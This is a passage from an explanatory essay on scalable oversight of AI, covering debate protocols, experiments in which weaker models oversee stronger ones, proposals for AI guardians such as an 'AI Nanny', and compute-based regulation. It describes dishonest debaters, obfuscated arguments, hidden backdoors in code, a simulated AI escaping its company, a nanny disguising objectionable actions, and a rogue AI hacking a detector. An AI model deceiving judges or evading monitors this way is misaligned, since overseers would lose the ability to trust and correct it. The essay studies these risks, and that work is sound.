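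The full-foresight claim is more plausible here than for chemical sales, because an overseer that could never have thought of a plan seems unlikely to foresee its consequences. If so, overseers would have to be about as capable as the best AI that advises people, and improve whenever it did. But some researchers argue that judging a plan can take much less ability than making one.

### Checking and finding

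A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. The check is the same however hard the puzzle was and whoever solved it. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find, so a small program can check a proof written by a far more capable AI.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question NP if a correct "yes" can be backed by evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. For a question of length 100, the square is 10,000, while 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits.

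Good advice often comes without such evidence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. If it recommends a move, only a player of about the same strength can tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, and the two copies can play on to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score.

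### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues propose supervising AI in the same way:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Each system tries to win, and one system's win is the other's loss.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one system, Alice, falsely states that there are 78,500 prime numbers up to a million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count that many, so Alice must also state how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and the other system, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in two and give a figure for each part, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about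 a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a range up to a trillion, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides argue perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains the questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. Without debate, the same judge could settle only questions in NP. In symbols, Alice can win an honest debate about question q if

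∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means Alice can open with a statement x₀ so that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a good answer x₂, and so on until the judge H accepts her case. PSPACE includes the problem of playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because human judges are not algorithms and no real AI argues perfectly.

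They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole picture each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, but it was only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance.

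### Where debate breaks down

The debaters in the digit experiment could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. Debate needs some evidence that neither side can misrepresent. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. The two sides must also not cooperate to deceive the judge, and they must be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Debate can also fail if the judge prefers whichever answer matches what he already believes.

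Debate can also fail on questions that involve chance, because a dishonest debater can describe a series of events that are each plausible but very unlikely to happen together. To defend the lake plan, it might list ten events that would together stop the microbe from spreading, each with an 80% chance. If the events are independent, all ten will happen only about 11% of the time. Irving and colleagues also doubt that debate works well when the answer depends on weighing many pieces of evidence together, because a debate follows only one line of argument.

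Long arguments may be the most serious difficulty. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one system wins by naming the first lemma that contains a mistake. This works only if the system can find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest system gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is false. A random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and the judge sees a critic who keeps objecting to correct steps. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

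The original theory of debate assumed that the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always win by simulating a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

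In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One system splits its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so it can express doubt without locating the flaw. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the method aims to reduce the risk from arguments that persuade a judge but are hard to evaluate. They also point out that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which argues that training by debate could produce honest systems, still relies on assumptions about obfuscated arguments.

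### Plans that resemble proofs

Unlike a proof, a plan rarely contains everything needed to check it, because whether it is harmless depends on facts about the world and on what happens after it begins.

An overseer can almost fully check some plans it could not have made. Suppose an AI finds an unusually cheap schedule for 200 flights, and the overseer has to make sure that no two aircraft will pass too close to each other. The overseer could never have found the schedule, but it can compare all 19,900 pairs of routes in a moment. The check assumes that pilots will follow their routes, which they usually do, and collision avoidance systems provide a backup if they don't. Plans for moving money under a fixed limit on losses are similar, as are changes to software that must meet a written specification. In each case somebody has defined the harm precisely, and the overseer can work out most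 of the answer from the text of the plan.

The lake plan is at the other extreme. An explanation might show that if the microbe dies below 10 °C and cannot exchange genes with wild bacteria, it will not survive the winter or pass on its new traits. An overseer with little knowledge of biology could follow that reasoning. But it could not tell from the explanation whether the microbe actually dies below 10 °C, and a debate would end with two AI systems disagreeing about a fact the judge cannot check. Go is easier to judge because the players can finish the game before anyone relies on the move, whereas nobody can release the microbe to see what happens and then take it back.

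Experiments can make a plan easier for the overseer to judge. If the landowner first keeps the microbe in a sealed, chilled tank for a month, the overseer can read a thermometer and count the surviving microbes. It can then check the claim about temperature directly, much like a pixel that the debaters cannot fake. The tank would not reveal harms that take ten years to appear, or that depend on how a whole river's wildlife responds.

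An overseer can also get help from a critic, which the comparison with proofs leaves out. Showing that a plan is harmless requires ruling out every route to a given harm, but a critic who wants to stop the plan needs to describe only one credible route. The overseer can then examine that route without having to think of it.

### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often weaker AI models succeed in overseeing stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape detection or control and the other tries to prevent it. They rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

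p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating at that game and E_H is its opponent's. A player rated 400 points lower should win about one game in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from a website where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer.

With the fitted curves, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability:

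| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, which of six is the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimates also already allow for help from intermediate models, in which a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so five checks that each work 95% of the time will all succeed only 77% of the time.

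The slopes of the curves are more useful than these percentages for deciding whether an overseer has to keep up with the planner. If skill at each role rises in a straight line with general ability, then keeping the same chance of success requires

extra ability for the overseer = extra ability for the planner × (m_H ÷ m_G)

where m_H is how much general ability helps the planner at this game and m_G is how much it helps the overseer. In Debate and Wargames, m_H was close to zero, so a more capable opponent was hardly more dangerous. In Mafia, ability helped both sides but helped the overseers more. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers much more, so an overseer would have to improve faster than its opponent just to stay level.

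In Backdoor Code, the more capable models were better at writing harmful functions that worked but no better at hiding them, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The Wargames result offers only limited reassurance, because the models were playing the part of an AI that wants to escape, which Engels and colleagues note is very different from escaping.

They also tested a simpler game in which extra ability can eventually stop helping the overseer. Two players count upwards, adding between 1 and 4 each turn, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always moves to 6, 11, 16 and 21 will beat any opponent, including a superintelligence. The best models found a winning strategy, and greater intelligence gained them nothing after that. An overseer with a task like this needs only a fixed amount of ability. Reading a valve command at a chemical plant may be such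 a task, but predicting the effects of a new microbe surely isn't.

### Newer experiments with critics and debates

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate in 2026. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy of that model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with a version in which the first model defended its answer without a critic. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and reward a judge for recognising both right and wrong answers.

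| Strong model | Judge | Problems each could solve alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but a critic's help made it much better at judging solutions from a model that could solve five in eight. This is good evidence that an overseer can judge some work it could not have done. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. An overseer would want this improvement because accepting a wrong answer corresponds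 to approving a dangerous plan.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Critics could raise objections that were easy to check, such as an input that made the program fail. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and they do not know whether the result holds for questions whose answers a program cannot check.

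Debate between AIs also helps human judges, but only modestly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners and organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one side, accuracy did not improve. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

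Debate had mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When a panel consisted of copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs. Using several copies of one model as overseers may therefore be little safer than using one.

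Weak judges may do better if the two advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The weakest judge probably improved because an agreement is easier to follow than a clever argument. But advisers rewarded for agreeing have less reason to expose each other's lies, so this format protects a weak overseer less than debate does if both advisers are dishonest.

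### Judging research proposals

Puzzles and programs have definite right answers, which plans often lack. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran a test closer to judging plans, asking AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

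The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs (about 55, compared with 46 for guessing). Baig and colleagues estimate that another human expert would agree on 77%. Nearly all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be wrong by about 10 percentage points, so it is hard to tell which models judge better.

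The comparison with people favours people more than it appears to, because the researchers discussed the proposals with each other and the models did not. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators confirmed this, and also that the researchers agreed no more than chance would predict until they had talked. The creator wrote that a fairer conclusion might be that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. The labels also record which proposal experts preferred, and nobody has carried out the research to find out whether they were right.

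Even so, the result weakens the idea that judging a plan is always easier than making one. Fable 5 is newer than the model that wrote the proposals, but it still struggled to choose between them. The difficulty probably came more from the question than from any gap in ability between the judge and the planner. If so, making overseers more capable in general may not be enough to make them good at such questions.

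Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed AI experiments, saw the results and designed more. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, so it could match their scores with less than half as much. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An overseer that can order a trial in a sealed tank is in a similar position, but one that has to approve or block the lake plan from its written description is more like the models in TASTE.

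### Refusing plans without a checkable explanation

A more capable planner therefore requires a more capable overseer when the overseer has to assess the plan's consequences for itself, but not when the plan comes with evidence the overseer can check completely, as with the flight schedule. A strong critic can reduce how much more capable the overseer must be, but somebody then has to supply a critic that is nearly as capable as the planner and has no reason to side with it.

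An overseer can avoid part of this problem by asking the planner for an explanation it can check, and refusing the plan if the planner doesn't provide one. Medicines regulators do something similar. They don't need to be able to invent a drug, because the company has to supply trial results before it can sell one. This approach applies the one-sided checker to plans instead of programs.

The digit experiment suggests that such a demand should make the planner commit to its claims at the start, so that it cannot change its story when challenged. The problem of obfuscated arguments is a reason to limit the explanation's length, and to count it against the planner if it cannot explain itself within that limit. The explanation should show that the plan cannot exceed certain bounds, since an account of why the plan is a good idea may be persuasive without being checkable. A planner that cannot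 explain why its microbe is safe could propose dredging the lake instead.

Suppose people submit 1,000 plans, 10 of them dangerous, and the overseer cannot check the explanations for 300, including 9 of the dangerous ones. If it refuses all 300, it stops those 9 but also 291 harmless plans. The tenth dangerous plan gets through because its explanation is false but convincing. A more capable planner might write more explanations like that one, so requiring explanations does not entirely remove the need for the overseer to become more capable as planners do.

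Whether 291 refusals are acceptable depends on what the plans were for. Irving and colleagues suggest that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, and that little would be lost by waiting for explainable ones if the delay is acceptable. A delay would be acceptable for a plan to clear algae from a lake, but perhaps not for a treatment during an epidemic. Requiring an explanation is practical only where plans already pass through a checkpoint, such as an order for custom DNA, a licence application or a request to release an organism into a river, because people can't be asked to justify everything they do.

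## Could an AI of limited intelligence be put in charge of preventing catastrophe?

An overseer that asks for explanations can judge only the plans people bring to it, and someone secretly preparing a mass killing will not bring one. Some writers have therefore proposed giving an AI the power to watch the whole world and stop catastrophes itself. They disagree about how intelligent it would need to be, and critics doubt anyone could build it safely.

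### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Goertzel argues for a temporary AI guardian. He thinks that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets small groups do more damage with less money and skill, and that human regulators are too slow to keep watch. He also thinks nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably treat people well. Under his proposal, a less powerful AI could keep the world safe while people worked on that problem, and would have to hand over control within 200 years.

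The nanny would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and would control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing the development of technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

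*Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes the nanny's intelligence as "mildly superhuman", but the 2011 article suggests that the nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. The nanny's intelligence is limited only compared with that of the AI it is meant to delay.

Goertzel relies on this intelligence to explain how the nanny would recognise a new technology smarter than itself. He compares the nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is less convincing if the people being supervised have AI tools nearly as capable as the nanny. Zookeepers also keep chimps out of trouble mostly with locks, which require little foresight about what a chimp will do.

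### Turchin's AI Police

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, looks for the same protection without superintelligence. He cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that a superintelligent guardian would bring back all the problems of control it was supposed to solve. His "AI Police" would rely on large amounts of data instead of general intelligence. It would look for signs of danger, as people treat smoke as a sign of fire, and find the researchers and companies doing banned work on AI. Turchin thinks it would do what intelligence agencies already do, but with no blind spots.

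Most of Turchin's plan is about how someone could get the power to run such a system everywhere. A nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, such as the ability to win a nuclear war or to learn all its enemies' secrets. It would then take over the world, set up the AI Police, and either ban advanced AI research or let it continue slowly. Turchin describes this as what a "rational" agent might do, but he does not recommend it. A state that overestimated its advantage could start a world war. He would much prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, though he thinks it would need AI Police too.

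Turchin also raises a dilemma close to the full-foresight claim. A world government that refused to build more advanced AI might be unable to foresee new dangers, while one that built it would face the control problem again. The dilemma is real for harms that nobody has thought of, because someone has to tell a narrow detector what to look for. It matters less for an attack with a known virus, since people can prepare the detector in advance.

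### Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached the idea of constant monitoring by a different argument. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019) proposes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing it. In one of his imaginary cases, "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear weapon from materials such as glass, metal and batteries. Punishment would not deter everybody, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would still cause mass destruction. One in a million of today's population is about 8,200 people.

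Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" illustrates the kind of policing that might be needed to prevent catastrophe. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the video and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about US$140 per person a year.

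The software in this scheme would not need superhuman intelligence, because the officers make the difficult judgements. Staffing need not be an obstacle. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a year, the officers would receive about 22 million false alarms a day. If each took five minutes to review, about 234,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them all, which is fewer people than several national armies employ.

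Missed attackers are a bigger problem. Bostrom argues that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from such a technology by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the answer might be one or thousands. An overseer that stopped half of them would achieve about as much. Suppose the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on. Then

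share of risk removed = log(1/m) ÷ log(N)

where N is the number of would-be attackers and m is the share of them that the overseer misses. With 8,200 attackers, the results are:

| Attackers stopped | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 99% | 51% |
| 99.9% | 77% |

Each tenfold cut in misses removes about another quarter of the original risk, which is a strong reason to want a better detector. But the table shows no point at which an overseer suddenly becomes useful, so it doesn't have to reach a particular level of intelligence first.

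A government could also catch more attackers if it were willing to imprison more innocent people. Bostrom considers a policy of locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if a few great cities had already been destroyed. With 8,200 plotters, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners.

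Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon or judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. He says little about the arguments against it, but warns that this does not mean they are weak. Such a system could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

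Bostrom also sees a problem with waiting until the danger is clear, because a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build and a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction at any time. Governments might build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but he accepts that this too could make oppression more likely.

A classifier trained on known weapons might also fail to recognise someone following a newly published weapon recipe, and detect only that they were handling glass and batteries. Once officials understood the recipe, they could update the software to detect its use, and how quickly they worked would matter more than how intelligent the software was.

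### Recognition, power and aims

A guardian must recognise danger, have the power to stop it, and have the right aims. Critics of AI guardians often discuss these requirements together, although a proposal can meet one and fail another. For example, a smoke alarm detects a fire but cannot put it out, while a firefighter who secretly starts fires can do both but has the wrong aims.

Turchin takes an objection about the AI's aims from Muehlhauser and Salamon. If a superintelligent nanny has all the usual control problems, then a safe one is about as hard to build as a fully benevolent AI. Vladimir Nesov went further in the comments on *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a LessWrong post about Goertzel's proposal. He thought the nanny seemed "even harder", because its designers face the usual difficulties and also have to make it carry out one specific wish. Another commenter argued that anyone able to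 program such goals into a smarter-than-human AI must already have found a way to state human values precisely.

These are good objections to Goertzel's nanny, which chooses its own actions to pursue goals, and they would apply even if it recognised every danger. They are weak objections to a program that compares images with a list and passes matches to a person, because such a program has no goals that could be wrong.

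The user jimrandomh, in the same discussion, criticised the nanny's inhibition against doing things most people would oppose. Whether people object to an action depends partly on how someone presents it, and the nanny could divide an objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces. It would then be up to the humans to recognise what the nanny was doing. However, jimrandomh thought that temporarily freezing an AI's intelligence below superintelligence was probably a good safeguard during development and testing.

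Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known objection is mainly about the AI's power. In an essay on the website of MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, he argues that an AI weak enough to be safe cannot stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so, and a harmless AI in one laboratory would not stop them.

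Yudkowsky's example of a powerful enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and chose it to show roughly how much power the task requires. The AI would have to design tiny machines and send them around the world to find the chips, and he thinks any AI capable of that would be dangerous unless its aims were right. He concludes that no weak, safe act would be enough.

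*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an AI that only writes mathematical proofs. It says such an AI might be safe if a worldwide regime stopped people from building any other kind, but then the regime would be preventing catastrophe, not the AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a modest AI to save the world by itself, but it leaves open whether a modest AI could help the regime's inspectors find violations.

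Power can also come from sources other than intelligence. One reader of Goertzel's proposal remarked that anybody who controlled all the robots it describes would need only mildly intelligent systems to do a lot of good. Police officers can stop people far more intelligent than themselves because they have legal authority, radios and colleagues.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) proposes spreading the power across many states and companies. Its example is an "AI immune system" of secure networks and devices that shut down equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Critch argues that gradual changes by many institutions would frighten rivals less than one laboratory planning to transform the world alone. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused.

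Other readers of Critch's post asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, a government agency or a researcher testing security. One pointed out that a detector that was complicated enough to make these distinctions and was updated often could probably be hacked. A rogue AI could then switch off the alarm before acting.

| Objection | Main concern |
|---|---|
| A nanny may not recognise technology smarter than itself | Recognition |
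| A detector may confuse rogue AI with other activity, or be hacked | Recognition |
| A safe nanny is as hard to build as a benevolent AI | Aims |
| Nothing weak enough to be safe can stop all dangerous AI | Power, and aims once the AI is powerful |
| A nanny could disguise what it is doing | Aims, and human recognition |

Only the first two objections directly concern whether an overseer needs superhuman intelligence to recognise danger. The best-known objections would still matter even if danger were easy to recognise.

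### Computing clusters as a precursor

Training dangerous AI is a useful test of recognition because it is one of the harms these guardians are supposed to prevent, and it has a visible precursor. Developers train the most capable models on very large clusters of chips. The number of chips they need is

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

An inspector doesn't need to understand how a large AI model works to find the site where it is being trained. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster draws about 40 megawatts. Chip makers would have records of the sale, and the electricity company would notice the demand.

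A rule based on computing clusters meets several of the conditions for a good rule, since a cluster is observable and leaves months to act. But a cluster shows only that someone is training a large model, and most large models don't cause catastrophes, so a law would also need to distinguish dangerous AI from harmless AI. Human-level ability at every task would be a poor threshold, because an AI that was superhuman only at strategy and persuasion might manipulate leaders into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise a photograph. A law also can't treat a model as safe just because it has no internet connection, since somebody could connect it later.

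A limit on computing power avoids this question by setting a number, as a speed limit does. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents. The law does not assume that every model above that number is dangerous, and it allows the European Commission to change the number.

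### How quickly a computing limit ages

The Commission may have to change it often, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training small models with different combinations of methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the computing needed in 2019 for the same result.

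At that rate, efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.9 each year. The run that needed 29,000 chips would need only about 650 six years later, drawing less than one megawatt. Inspectors would find it much harder to pick out from ordinary data centres. To keep catching models of the same ability, a regulator would have to lower the limit according to

limit after t years = original limit ÷ 1.9ᵗ

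Progress may have become faster since then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

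A computing limit does not necessarily become outdated seven times as fast now, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computing, and the limit would still cover those larger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and trained bigger models. If so, part of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up. Gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

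Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more at larger scales. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Someone hiding below the limit may therefore gain less from new methods than the leading companies do, in which case the limit would stay effective for longer than those companies' progress suggests.

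Another option is to limit loss itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a measure that developers could share when they set safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as each company stopping at agreed limits until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers this to a limit on computing alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency.

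Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

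Loss is also much harder to see from outside. An inspector can find a large cluster from its electricity use, but can't measure loss without the developer's cooperation, which a secret project won't give. A regulator could choose whom to inspect based on how much computing power they use, then test their models directly. People of ordinary intelligence can design such a scheme, but they have to keep revising it.

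### Who controls the guardian

Even an accurate guardian would need somebody to decide what it should look for. Software that can recognise someone making a bomb on video can probably also learn to recognise someone printing leaflets against the government. Changing the target might require only some new training examples, so accurate recognition makes it more important who controls the list of actions treated as harmful.

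Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only activities that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, such as destroying cities. This limit would prevent many abuses, though large majorities have sometimes strongly disapproved of harmless minorities. A legislature could reduce that danger by publicly listing each class of harm and requiring evidence that it could kill very large numbers of people.

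Someone independent also has to review mistakes. In the Panopticon, both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Turchin worries that overcentralised systems often have a blind spot at their centre, and that corrupt officials could use the AI Police for private profit. A court outside the system could hear appeals from people the officers had stopped, if it could see the evidence. It would learn less about attackers the system had missed, so auditors would also need to stage mock attacks and count how many got through.

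A time limit gives less protection than it seems to. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Althaus's post, compared Goertzel's 200-year mandate with Britain's income tax, which Parliament introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and still renews every year. Jimrandomh pointed out that the more intelligent AI due to take over from the nanny would itself be a threatening technology, so the nanny would have to allow research that its other goals required it to prevent.

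The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

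The ban distinguishes judging people by what they are like from judging them by what they do. An overseer would break the law if it flagged a man because of his age, neighbourhood and personality, but if it flagged his purchase of a restricted chemical, it would not be relying solely on a profile. Because of the word "solely", a police force could add one weak fact to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applied.

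The AI Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Turchin expects a worldwide AI Police to begin inside the intelligence service of a nuclear power, where this ban would not apply.
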